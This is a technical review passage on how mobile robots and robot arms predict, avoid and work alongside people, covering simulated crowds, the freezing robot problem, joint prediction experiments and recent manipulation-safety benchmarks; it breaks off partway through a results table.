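Wang and colleagues took videos from the internet that people had filmed while walking through cities. From each video, they estimated where the ground was clear and how the pedestrians moved. They then replayed the pedestrians' movements around a simulated robot that had to reach a point at least 15 metres ahead. Their trained robot succeeded in 92.6% of 2,155 test episodes.

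For comparison, they replaced the robot's path with that of the person who had held the camera. The person's path passed the collision test in only 72% of episodes. The simulator registered a collision with a pedestrian in 21% and with a fixed obstacle in 7%.

Most of these collisions cannot have happened, because people filming walking tours do not bump into someone in one of every five clips. One likely cause of the false ones is that the simulator gave the walker the robot's footprint, a rectangle 0.7 metres long and 0.5 metres wide, and represented each pedestrian as a 0.25-metre disc. If 0.25 metres is the radius, the simulator registers a collision whenever the walker passes beside someone with less than half a metre between their centres. Two adults with shoulders 41 centimetres wide can pass more closely than that without touching.

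Errors in estimating positions from a single moving camera probably also contributed, especially to the collisions with fixed obstacles. The simulator replayed the pedestrians and the person with the camera along the paths they really took, and the pedestrians had already reacted to that person in the original video. Their failure to react to the robot therefore can't explain the collisions, though it could if the robot had taken a new path.

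A robot wider than a person needs more room, so the test is a reasonable check on the robot. But a "collision" in it can be a pass that two people would consider normal. The trained robot's higher success rate therefore doesn't show that it walks through crowds better than people do, especially since it had trained to pass this test and the people with cameras were just walking. Rescoring the recorded walkers with a person-sized footprint would show how much of the 28% failure rate comes from the robot's shape and how much from errors in the reconstruction.

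If researchers had set the acceptable distance by watching people on busy streets, it would have been smaller than the distance this simulator enforces. A robot that must keep more distance than people give each other on a busy street may have to wait for a large enough gap that never appears.

### Making the context an input

Defenders of a common rule can reply that it was always meant to vary with the situation. The separation formula already depends on speed and braking, so a fuller rule could also depend on what the robot is holding, what the person is doing and how urgent the job is. The robot would always follow the instruction "keep the distance D(x)", where x describes the context and D(x) is the distance in metres.

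Logically, this always works, because a developer can combine any set of separate rules into one by making the task an input. The combined rule might give half a metre in the hallway, zero during a handover, and so on. Being able to write such a rule therefore proves nothing. The reply is interesting only if D also works well in situations its designers did not consider.

The semantic safety filter by Brunke and colleagues attempts this by using a language model to work out what limits apply to the object in the gripper. The language model adds information that the separation formula lacks, such as differences between a knife and a sponge that their weight does not reveal. An extra margin of 0.3 metres for a knife, for example, would increase the minimum distance from 1.09 to 1.39 metres. A hot drink could also need an extra margin, because a spill could burn someone.

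If the language model widens a margin unnecessarily, the robot wastes time or blocks the hallway, but if it wrongly narrows one, someone may get hurt. An engineer could therefore let the model increase the stopping distance but never reduce it. This would use context safely for the knife in the hallway, but it would prevent the handover, which requires the robot to come closer than the formula allows.

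D can also be learned from people's judgements, at least for comfort. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, give two reasons to take the robot's task into account. A robot has to enter someone's personal space to hand them an object, but should normally stay out of it. Driving past people at high speed is also more appropriate for a robot with urgent medical equipment than for one returning to its charger.

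The researchers collected 4,427 robot trajectories, 182 of them real and the rest simulated. People watched an overhead video of each one, read a description of the robot's job and rated the robot's behaviour from 0 to 1. A language model converted each description into ten numbers, including the urgency of the task, its risk and how far the robot should keep from people. A neural network learned to predict the ratings from these numbers and the movements.

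On trajectories not used in training, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.797 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The robot's minimum distance from people had a correlation of only 0.009, partly because this type of correlation measures only straight-line relationships. When Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues compared only the order of the scores, the correlation for minimum distance rose to 0.397, still well below the network's 0.684. The share of time the robot spent within 0.4 metres of someone had a somewhat stronger correlation than minimum distance, at −0.422. The minus sign means that more time close to people went with lower ratings.

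The network's scores also changed sensibly with context. When the robot was described as carrying samples of a deadly virus, the network gave lower scores to moving fast and to passing close to people. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher, the network rated coming close as more acceptable and gave the slowest speed a score of almost zero. These were made-up test cases without ratings from people, so they show that the network had learned to treat the contexts differently, but not that its scores were right.

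The descriptions contributed little to its accuracy. The average error was 0.160 with all the inputs, 0.162 without the numbers for urgency, 0.161 without those for risk, and 0.165 without those for importance. Removing the information about intrusions into personal space raised the error to 0.191. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suspect that the language model's numbers were inconsistent. The groups of numbers may also overlap, so that the network could make up for the loss of one by using the others. Removing all of them together would be a better test of whether context matters.

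The choice of tasks may also have hidden the effect. In every trajectory, the robot was travelling to a point in a room, and only the description of its purpose changed. There were no handovers, and nobody was guiding or following the robot. These data can show whether a metric adjusts to the urgency of a journey, but not whether it would apply to a task in which the robot has to come within reach of someone.

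The ratings also represent a narrow range of opinion. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues kept the ratings of 22 of their 49 participants, removing people who had skipped control questions, answered inconsistently or disagreed strongly with the average. This makes the data less noisy, but it also removes some of the differences between people that Takayama and Pantofaru found. Someone who wants twice as much room as everyone else may still be answering reliably. The participants also watched a robot pass a dot on a screen, which is not the same as feeling a real robot move behind them.

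A learned score of this kind can help a robot choose among safe movements, but the robot should not use it to determine which movements are safe. One of the ten numbers is the language model's estimate of how far the task would justify bumping into a human. That estimate may help predict what people think of a robot hurrying to a fire. But a robot trained on this score alone could learn that knocking someone over is acceptable if the errand is urgent enough.

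## Can people's movements be predicted apart from the robot's own plan?

To keep its distance from someone who is walking, a robot has to plan around where she will be in a second or two. Engineers usually split this work between two programs. One tracks the people nearby and forecasts their paths, and the other chooses a route that stays clear of the forecasts. This predict-then-plan design suits a robot with many jobs, because a forecaster that doesn't need the robot's plan as input could work unchanged in all of them. But people also watch the robot, so their paths depend partly on its movements.

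### Why a cautious planner freezes

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem" in 2010. According to *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists.

Suppose a robot 0.5 metres wide wants to pass between two people with 1.2 metres of clear space between them. It can see where they are now, but the standard deviation of its forecast, a measure of the typical error, grows by 0.1 metres per second for each person. To be reasonably sure of missing them, the planner leaves a margin of two standard deviations on each side. After two seconds, each margin is 0.4 metres, and the usable gap is

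1.2 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 metres

The robot doesn't fit through the gap. If the other gaps in the crowd are no wider, the planner will classify every path as unsafe. But if it predicts that each person will move aside by 0.15 metres, the gap becomes 0.7 metres and the robot can go through.

A better forecast would also solve this case. If the error grew half as fast, the gap after two seconds would be 0.8 metres. Trautman argues that accuracy cannot solve the problem in general. If two people are walking only 0.4 metres apart, even a perfect forecast leaves the robot no room, though both might happily let it pass. During one test in a cafeteria, a robot that didn't expect people to make room for it took such an evasive route that it hit a wall.

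Slides by Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, give the formal version. For any forecaster,

lowest expected cost with an uncertain forecast ≥ expected lowest cost with the future known

In a dense crowd, the right-hand side can be very high, and better forecasting cannot bring the left-hand side below it. The inequality holds only if people's paths don't depend on what the robot does. A planner that drops this assumption can find better routes, because people will make some of the room the robot needs only once it starts to move.

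### Letting the plan change the forecast

The simplest way to drop the assumption is to expect everyone to give way. Trautman and Patel reject this because the robot would act as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. They prefer joint prediction, which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and gives a probability to each combination of paths. If f_R is the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ are the paths of n people and z is what the sensors have recorded so far, then

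p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ | z) ∝ ψ(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) × p(f_R | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(fₙ | z)

The model keeps a separate forecast for each person and adds a term, ψ, that reduces the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close. For every pair of paths at every moment, ψ contributes a factor of 1 − α exp(−d/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness reduces the probability.

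In the hallway, the home robot might go ahead or wait, and the resident might walk straight on or step aside. Suppose her past movement alone suggests a 20% chance that she steps aside, and the robot's goal favours going ahead over waiting by 0.9 to 0.1. If both go straight, they nearly touch, so ψ is 0.05.

| Robot | Resident | Separate forecasts | ψ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | Walks straight on | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
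| Goes ahead | Steps aside | 0.9 × 0.2 | 1 | 0.180 |
| Waits | Walks straight on | 0.1 × 0.8 | 1 | 0.080 |
| Waits | Steps aside | 0.1 × 0.2 | 1 | 0.020 |

In the most likely combination, the robot goes ahead and she steps aside. The robot takes the first step of that plan, looks again and recalculates. Her chance of stepping aside is now 0.18/0.216, or 83%, if the robot goes ahead, but still 20% if it waits.

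The rise from 20% to 83% comes entirely from ψ. The robot has observed nothing about this resident that supports the higher figure, which is wrong if she is reading her phone. A robot that relies on joint prediction therefore still has to be able to stop when a person doesn't yield as expected.

### The cafeteria experiments

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) tested joint prediction at lunchtime in a university cafeteria. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the drinks. People hardly noticed its first body, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, but the robot received data only on the five people most likely to collide with it. The researchers recorded 488 runs over about three months.

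An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Runs stopped this way counted as unsafe, so the results measure the operator's judgement of danger rather than actual collisions.

The main comparison was between two planners that both forecast where each person was heading, such as a particular food counter. The separate planner forecast people separately, and the joint planner also used ψ. The separate planner was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63%) and the joint planner in 21 of 108 (19%). The table groups these runs by how crowded the room was.

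| Crowd density | Separate forecasts | Joint prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 17 of 52 unsafe (33%) | 8 of 74 unsafe (11%) |
| Middle | 48 of 58 unsafe (83%) | 8 of 29 unsafe (28%) |
| Highest, above about 0.8 people per square metre | 15 of 16 unsafe (94%) | 5 of 5 unsafe (100%) |

Trautman and colleagues report that the separate planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the joint planner, but this was partly because the joint planner happened to run in thinner crowds. Based on the unsafe rates in the table, the joint planner would have been unsafe in about 30% of runs if it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the separate planner. Joint prediction still halves the rate, but neither planner could cope when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder.

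The room may also have exaggerated the benefit. Trautman and colleagues explain that the separate planner, which acted as if nobody could see the robot, tended to send it creeping along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. In an open square, the robot might have taken a harmless detour.

They also tested a much simpler planner, which drove straight towards the goal at up to 0.3 metres per second and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. It forecast people's movements only half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop. This planner was never unsafe, but it could not make progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Usable paths existed in denser crowds, because people steering the robot by remote control completed 85 runs without an emergency stop, including some in those conditions. In this cafeteria, a separate forecast was enough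 to prevent harm, but joint prediction mattered for getting across the room.

### Do more accurate forecasts help?

If separate forecasts failed because they were inaccurate, more accurate ones should make the robot safer or faster. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested this in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, using a self-balancing robot in a 3.6 by 4.5 metre space. They ran the same planner with either a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians or a constant-velocity model, which assumes that each person keeps walking at their current speed and in their current direction.

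In one condition, three people walked naturally. In the others, one person either walked straight ahead without trying to avoid the robot or suddenly turned back. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and true positions when the network produced 20 possible futures.

| People's behaviour | Neural network | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.26 m | 0.39 m |
| Ignoring the robot | 0.28 m | 0.33 m |
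| Turning back | 0.35 m | 0.46 m |

Despite the smaller errors, the robot was not significantly safer or faster in any condition. With only 10 or 20 trials for each combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with the network, an impression that distance and travel time don't measure.

The network's advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. When it made a single prediction, it was more accurate than constant velocity only with cooperative people. In simulation, Poddar and colleagues scored only the most accurate of its 20 predictions. If they did the same in the lab, part of the improvement was useless to the robot, which can't tell in advance which prediction will be most accurate.

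The network forecast the robot and the people together, so this is also weak evidence against joint prediction. But the planner didn't have to follow the path the network predicted for the robot. Whenever the planner chose another path, the forecast for the people was based on a robot movement that never happened.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people, two at a time, build towers of blocks in a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove between their tables at up to 0.3 metres per second. Half the sessions took place in Michigan with a slim 25-kilogram robot, and half in Toulouse with a bulky 227-kilogram one. A motion-capture system gave the robot everyone's exact position, so errors in detecting people could not affect the comparison.

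Each pair of participants worked alongside five versions of the robot. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep moving at a constant velocity. The other two used joint models, one a neural network and the other a planner called CoHAN, which assumes that people and the robot will share the work of avoiding each other. The constant-velocity assumption gave the most accurate forecasts at both sites, with average errors of 1.15 metres in Michigan and 0.93 metres in Toulouse over a 4.8-second horizon.

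More accurate forecasts were associated with slightly lower productivity and had no clear relationship with how uncomfortable people felt or how hard they found the work. The robot that ignored people reached its goals fastest, and people and robot together were more productive than with either joint model. Because this robot couldn't avoid anyone, its efficiency depended on people keeping out of its way, much like the accommodation work that Pelikan and colleagues filmed on English pavements. Participants reported less discomfort with the joint neural network than with the robot that ignored them, but not less than with the constant-velocity forecast.

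Accuracy was a poor guide partly because an average error doesn't show which way a forecast was wrong. Suppose a woman is crossing the robot's path, and two forecasts of her position are each off by half a metre. One places her too far back, so the robot calculates that it has time to pass in front of her and blocks her way. The other places her too far ahead, which makes the robot less likely to pass in front of her. Both forecasts get the same score. Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with the same average error differed widely in how well they matched people's speed and the directness of their paths.

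Stratton and colleagues also tested the assumption behind ψ by measuring how much the robot and the people each changed course to avoid a future collision. A positive score means moving to avoid a collision, and a negative score means heading more directly into one. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.032 and the people −0.041, so on average the people there did not help avoid collisions. Many of them ignored the slim robot and reached around it to place a block.

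As a result, CoHAN's average forecast error was 0.95 metres in Toulouse, close to the best, but 1.51 metres in Michigan, the worst of any model there. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people yielded more to the bulkier robot, although the sites also differed in culture and in participants' ages. In the worked example, the extra 0.3 metres appears only if both people yield. A developer who measured yielding with a large robot and used the same figure for a small one could send the small robot into a 0.4-metre gap that doesn't open.

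### Learned navigators and simulated crowds

Many recent systems learn to navigate in simulation instead of following an explicit forecast. The conclusions we can draw from them about real people depend on how the simulated people move. If the simulated people follow fixed paths, the robot can't affect them, so forecasting their movements separately from its plan is correct simply because of how the simulation was built, and expecting anyone to yield is a mistake. If they always step aside, even a reckless robot can look safe. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which a robot that made no attempt to avoid collisions was safer than one that did, because the simulated people gave way so readily.

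In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) trained a robot among simulated people who could not see it, so it had to do all the avoiding. In the tests, the people could see the robot and react to it.

The JESSI system has one module that estimates people's positions and velocities from laser scans, along with the uncertainty of each estimate, and another that chooses the robot's movements. The researchers first trained the people module by itself, then tried three ways of continuing the training. They used the navigation reward to train both modules, trained both but used the reward only for the movement module, or froze the people module. The tests used 1 to 10 people and 1 to 5 fixed obstacles in nine kinds of scene.

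| System | Reached the goal | Hit a person | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People module reshaped by the navigation reward | 94.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| People module trained separately alongside | 94.9% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| People module frozen | 95.1% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Plain network with no people module | 92.9% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Planner with an explicit forecast of collision risk | 79.6% | 0.1% | 18.5% |

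The frozen module worked as well as the others, except that joint training did slightly better at leaving room around people. This is good evidence that developers can build a module that detects people separately and keep it fixed while a navigation policy learns to use it. But the module estimates only where people are and how they are moving now, so the policy still had to learn what they would do next. Every scene also had the same task, reaching a goal, so the result doesn't show that the frozen module would work for a different task.

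We can learn little about safety from the table, because every system hit people in 0.3% of runs or fewer. That includes the plain network, which was trained without any information about which laser readings came from people. The simulated people were also avoiding the robot. Repeating the tests with people who ignored it would show how much of the low collision rate was due to the robot.

The last row shows the freezing robot problem again, 16 years after Trautman and Krause described it. This planner uses JESSI's estimates of people to calculate the risk of collision along each possible path. Van Der Meer and colleagues observed that when the uncertainty about people's positions grew too large, every path looked too dangerous and the robot failed to reach the goal. In a second set of tests with more open space, the planner reached the goal in 96.7% of runs and ran out of time in only 3.3%.

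JESSI rarely froze, although it had trained only with people who never made room for it. A policy can therefore learn to get through a moderately busy simulated space without an explicit model of cooperation, at least when the people in the test do cooperate.

How people appear to the robot's sensor also matters. Many mobile robots carry a laser scanner 10 to 20 centimetres above the floor, which detects a pedestrian's legs as two separate objects and misses the front of her shoes. Most simulators represent her as a single disc. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, built a simulator in which each foot stays planted while the other swings forward. They trained the same network once with legs and once with discs, then tested both versions in new scenes where people had legs.

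The version trained on legs reached its goal in 95.1% of runs, against 73.1% for the version trained on discs. Its rate of "active collisions", which means driving into a person ahead or hitting a fixed obstacle, was 3.3%, against 24.5% for the disc version. When someone was close in front, the leg version stopped or nearly stopped 32.4% of the time and the disc version 2.9%.

Vaglio and colleagues also made people ignore the robot in training and react to it in testing, so both collision rates might be higher among distracted pedestrians. But both versions faced the same crowds, and the difference between them is much larger than any difference between JESSI's training methods. Part of that difference is unsurprising, because only one version had been trained on anything like the test. For developers, perceiving people accurately can matter more than whether perception is trained jointly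 with the policy. Accurate perception is also easy to reuse, since legs produce the same scan whether the robot is carrying tea or laundry.

In SONG, a simulator by Huang and colleagues, people follow fixed paths and never react. Huang and colleagues tested four learned navigators that had been trained outside SONG. The table shows how often each navigator reached its goal in the easy scenes and in separate tests without people.

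| Navigator | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 21.5% | 39.5% |
| NavDP | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| iPlanner | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| SocialNav | 19.0% | 41.0% |

Removing the people helped every navigator, but each still failed in more than half of its runs, mostly by hitting walls and furniture. SocialNav was designed to forecast human movement, yet it hit a person in 53.5% of the easy runs with people. In an unfamiliar setting, a navigator may be so bad at avoiding obstacles that its model of people makes little difference.

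People steering the robot from a keyboard reached the goal in 95.5% of the easy runs, but in the hardest scenes they hit a simulated person 18.5% of the time. In the cafeteria, remote operators had never needed an emergency stop. The comparison is loose, because the keyboard operators saw only through the robot's camera, but it fits the idea that moving safely through a crowd depends partly on how the crowd behaves.

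### When a separate forecast is enough

The worked example can be turned into a rule of thumb. If two people have a clear gap D between them, the robot has width w and the error for each person grows by s metres per second, then the gap still looks wide enough for

t = (D − w) / 4s

seconds. With D = 1.2, w = 0.5 and s = 0.1, this gives 1.75 seconds. In a sparser crowd with gaps of 2 metres, it gives 3.75 seconds. If people are really only 0.4 metres apart, the result is negative, and no separate forecast will ever show a way between them.

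How far ahead the robot has to look depends mainly on how long it takes to stop, since it can make a new forecast before committing itself further. The cafeteria robot needed half a second to stop, well within the 1.75-second limit. The home robot has to brake gently when it carries tea, so it needs 1.5 seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second, which is barely within the limit. At 2 metres per second, it would have to look 2 seconds ahead, and the gap would seem closed.

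A separate model of people is therefore enough when the robot is slow, can stop quickly and has gaps wider than itself to move through. Most hallways and many shops meet these conditions. This is consistent with the experiments, where the planner that looked half a second ahead was always safe. For robots moving at walking pace or slower, assuming that people keep a constant velocity also worked as well as more elaborate forecasts. In dense crowds, a robot with such a model can stay safe only by giving up progress, so to keep moving safely it has to consider how people will respond to its plan.

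Even joint prediction doesn't tie the model of people to a particular job. The forecaster needs the robot's candidate path but not the reason for taking it, so the same forecaster could be used with both a delivery policy and a cleaning policy. But people may not always yield by the same amount, so developers would have to measure that again for a robot of a different size, and perhaps for the same robot when it is carrying something people don't want to bump into.

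Designers can also build the safety layer without the assumption that people will give way. At 0.3 metres per second, a robot that brakes steadily to a halt in half a second travels only 7.5 centimetres while braking. It can edge towards a narrow gap because joint prediction suggests that people will make room, and the safety layer can still stop it if they don't. The robot carrying tea at 1.5 metres per second needs far more distance to stop, so it may detect too late that nobody is moving aside.

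## Do robots that are better at manipulation behave better around people?

A robot crossing a crowded room only has to get past people, but an arm loading a dishwasher works within their reach, and they may want the same plate. Developers might hope that arms will get better at keeping clear of people's hands as they get better at such jobs, since both require good perception and precise movement. They would then not have to build safe behaviour separately.

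### A benchmark with simulated people

HARP-Bench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, puts a simulated robot arm at a table with an animated person (the avatar). Its 37 tasks cover the four kinds of human activity introduced earlier: unrelated work nearby (10 tasks), doing part of the robot's job (10), interrupting it (10) and signalling the goal (7). Many tasks are versions of the same job. For example, when the robot has to stack three bowls, the avatar may be busy with something else, stack one of the bowls herself, or pick one up to look at it.

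The avatars replay recorded human movements according to a script. An interruption starts when the gripper gets near the relevant object, so the avatar always reaches in at an awkward moment. The avatar doesn't react to the robot, whereas the resident at the dishwasher would probably pull her hand back.

In *HABIT* (2026), a simulated run counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task without touching the avatar. Physical robots must also avoid touching anything the person is holding.

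### What a planner loses by ignoring people

Zhou and colleagues first tested two hand-written planners, with 100 runs of each task. Both receive the exact position of every object, use the same grasps and plan movements in the same way. The informed planner, unlike the uninformed one, also receives the avatar's pose, the start and end of her action, and what the robot should do next as a result. The table gives their success rates and those of π0, the most successful learned policy in the benchmark.

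| What the avatar does | Informed planner | Uninformed planner | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works nearby | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Does part of the task | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Signals the goal | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Interrupts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| All 37 tasks | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

When the planner ignored the avatar, it lost almost none of its successes if she was a bystander, about half if she did some of the work, and all of them if she interrupted. This is consistent with the idea that a robot needs to understand people's actions mainly when those actions change its task.

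The zero is partly a result of the design. The avatar picks up the object that the robot is about to grasp, so a planner that can't detect her will reach for the object in her hand or for the place where it used to be. The average of 0.38 for signalled goals also combines very different results. In every run, the uninformed planner opened a microwave for an avatar carrying a plate, because that was already its task. In another task, the avatar has been chopping vegetables and holds out the knife for the robot to put away. The informed planner always succeeded at this, while the uninformed planner and all four learned policies never did.

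The comparison can't show whether the avatar's pose or the robot's next step made the difference. A safety layer would use the pose, which means the same thing in every task. The next step depends on the task, because a raised hand holding a knife means something different from a raised hand holding a bowl. Testing a third planner that received only the pose would show how many of the lost runs come from failing to avoid the avatar and how many from failing to understand her.

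### Was the nearby avatar ever in the way?

The collision figures suggest that the score of 0.97 shows only that this bystander kept out of the arm's path, not that robots can safely ignore bystanders. The uninformed planner hit the avatar in 29.9% of its 3,700 runs, or about 1,106 runs. It failed in only 28 of the 1,000 runs with the avatar working nearby, so at most 28 of those runs had collisions. It must therefore have hit the avatar in at least about 40% of the other 2,700 runs.

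If a planner that cannot detect the avatar rarely hits her, she is rarely in the way, so a high score in this condition is not evidence that a robot avoids people. A benchmark could measure avoidance by keeping only the scenes in which such a planner collides with her, but HARP-Bench would keep at most 28 of every 1,000 runs with a nearby avatar. In the hallway, by contrast, the resident walks straight towards the robot, and a robot that ignored her would collide with her nearly every time.

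The informed planner didn't rely on distance to avoid collisions either. It never hit the avatar, even though its closest approach averaged 15.8 centimetres. Both the half-metre rule and the thirty-centimetre rule would have interrupted a typical run, although the robot did nothing wrong.

### More successes and more collisions

Zhou and colleagues trained four policies on 11,100 simulated demonstrations, 300 for each task. π0 and SmolVLA are vision-language-action models, while ACT and Diffusion Policy are networks that learn only by imitation. The last column shows the collision rate divided by the success rate.

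| Policy | Success | Runs with a collision | Average closest distance | Collisions per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 1.1 |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 1.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 1.9 |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 3.6 |

π0 completed the most tasks but hit the avatar twice as often as ACT did. Skill doesn't simply make robots more dangerous, however, because SmolVLA was the least successful and collided most. π0 and ACT also look much alike once collisions are set against completed jobs. A household that needs ten jobs done would see about as many collisions with either, though with ACT it would have to wait through many more failed attempts. Zhou and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of these differences could change with another training run.

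The versions of the bowl task come close to holding skill constant. π0 stacked the bowls in 93% of runs with the avatar working nearby, so it had clearly learned the task. The rate fell to 32% when she picked up a bowl to inspect it and to 2% when she stacked one herself, and better grasping would not close that gap.

Learned policies can still learn to respond usefully to people from task demonstrations. In one task, the robot had to put food in a skillet while the avatar took away a piece and later returned it. ACT succeeded in 51% of these runs, about the same as when the avatar was only working nearby (49%), while the uninformed planner never succeeded. The demonstrations included the interruption, so ACT could learn to wait for the food. But in most of the other interrupted tasks, its success rate was between 0 and 15%.

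### Training with a person in the scene

To measure what such demonstrations add, Zhou and colleagues trained ACT separately on each of 25 tasks, using either 300 robot-only demonstrations or 300 demonstrations with the avatar present.

| Training data | Nobody present | Works nearby | Does part of the task | Interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Avatar present | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

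The success rate of ACT trained on robot-only data fell from 0.42 to 0.14 when the avatar was nearby. She was hardly ever in the way, and the uninformed planner's success rate barely fell in the same condition. ACT probably did worse because she changed the camera images. The planner received a list of object positions, which an extra person doesn't alter, while ACT had to find the objects in images unlike any it had trained on.

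Ordinary objects can have the same effect. *Distracted Robot* (2025) tested vision-language-action models in 6,000 simulated scenes with extra household items on the table, and the clutter lowered performance by up to 34%. Developers may therefore need to keep a bystander's presence from confusing the robot's perception before they can address her safety. A modular system with a reliable object detector would have an advantage, because its motion planner doesn't have to process her appearance.

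Training with the avatar helped in every condition with someone nearby and barely reduced performance when nobody was there. The gains were small, though, and the robot still succeeded less than half as often with someone nearby as in an empty scene. Zhou and colleagues don't separate collisions from other failures in this comparison, so the robot may have become better at finding objects without becoming better at avoiding people.

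In tests on a physical arm that had to put objects in a bin, a policy trained on robot-only data succeeded in 12 of 30 trials with nobody present, 4 of 30 when a person put in one of the objects, and none of 30 when a person picked up the robot's target object. Training on simulated demonstrations with an avatar raised successes from 4 to 10 when the person put in an object, though that difference could be due to chance. When the person picked up the target object, the policy trained with the avatar also failed all 30 trials.

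Zhou and colleagues did not test the nearby-work condition on the physical arm because their equipment couldn't measure the distance between robot and person precisely. The hardware tests therefore include no results for someone who is only a bystander.

### Avoiding a hand

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 75 simulated tasks in five groups of 15. Two groups involve people. In one, the robot works with a simulated person, and in the other it has to steer around a hand holding an object in mid-air. The other three cover grasping objects in the right place, avoiding obstacles on a table and refusing harmful instructions.

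Eight vision-language-action models were trained on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. Breaking a safety rule ended a run and counted as a failure. The table averages success rates over the three levels of difficulty in each group.

| Model | Grasping | Working with a person | Avoiding a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.8% | 85.6% | 55.1% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 45.1% | 77.8% | 51.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 43.5% | 72.2% | 51.6% |
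| VLA-JEPA | 40.5% | 74.6% | 48.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 38.2% | 72.7% | 50.7% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 25.6% | 2.9% |
| UniVLA | 23.1% | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| OpenVLA | 6.0% | 8.9% | 6.9% |

Except for π0, the models that grasped best also did best around people. But a robot that can't pick up a bowl fails every test, whether or not it comes near anyone. Collision rates are more informative, and Cui and colleagues report a few. In tests with hands in unfamiliar poses, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%, so in the other 38.7% it failed without hitting anything. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded less often (42.7%) but collided only slightly more often (11.7%), so most of the gap in success between the two models came from failures without a collision.

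Some of the levels test less than their names suggest. At the hardest level of working with a person, only the wording of the instruction changes, so a high score is evidence of how well the model handles language. At the middle level of the hand tasks, the hand moves along a fixed line or circle whatever the robot does. Seven of the eight models did better with the moving hand than with the still one, but the levels use different tasks, and the moving hand may have left the robot's path free part of the time.

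Another experiment addresses more directly whether greater skill makes a robot safer. Cui and colleagues trained two of the models on demonstrations of the tasks without the hazards, then tested them in hazardous scenes.

| Model and training | Success | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no training on these tasks | 0.7% | 75.7% |
| π0.5, tasks without hazards | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no training on these tasks | 0.0% | 80.3% |
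| OpenVLA-OFT, tasks without hazards | 10.7% | 64.0% |

Learning the tasks made both robots more capable, but they still collided in about three runs out of five. Demonstrations that include hazards seem to reduce collisions far more. With 50 of these demonstrations per task, π0.5 collided in 12.7% of the runs with unfamiliar hands, and with 500 it still collided in 10.0%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the same increase cut collisions from 20.0% to 11.7%. These rates come from a separate test, so they are not exactly comparable with those in the table, but the gap is very large.

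π0.5's path also depended on whether obstacles were present, at least for tabletop objects. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from a tabletop scene, it moved straight to its target, although its demonstrations had curved around them.

In the test with unfamiliar hands, a conventional motion planner that was given the exact position of everything succeeded in 87.0% of runs and never collided. The same planner had generated the robots' training demonstrations, none of which showed the unfamiliar hands. As with the informed planner in HARP-Bench, general-purpose geometry was enough to avoid people once the program had their positions. No camera provides positions this exact, and even with them the planner couldn't tell that a person holding out a hand wants the knife.

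### Successful but unsafe

The largest comparison of skill and safety, *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), does not include people. It scored 24 vision-language-action models on two existing sets of simulated tasks, one at a table and the other in kitchens. The benchmark, which is unrelated to the SafeVLA training method, checks for excessive force, tilting a held object, letting it slip, overloading the robot's joints, hitting the robot's own body, and moving other objects by more than 5 millimetres. Fan and colleagues call those other objects, such as a salt shaker, "bystanders".

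Their results still bear on whether more skilled robots are more careful in general. Fifteen of the models completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, and each broke a safety limit in 18 to 28% of its runs. In the kitchens, the following five models started from the same conditions.

| Model | Completed the task | Stayed within the limits | Completed it but broke a limit |
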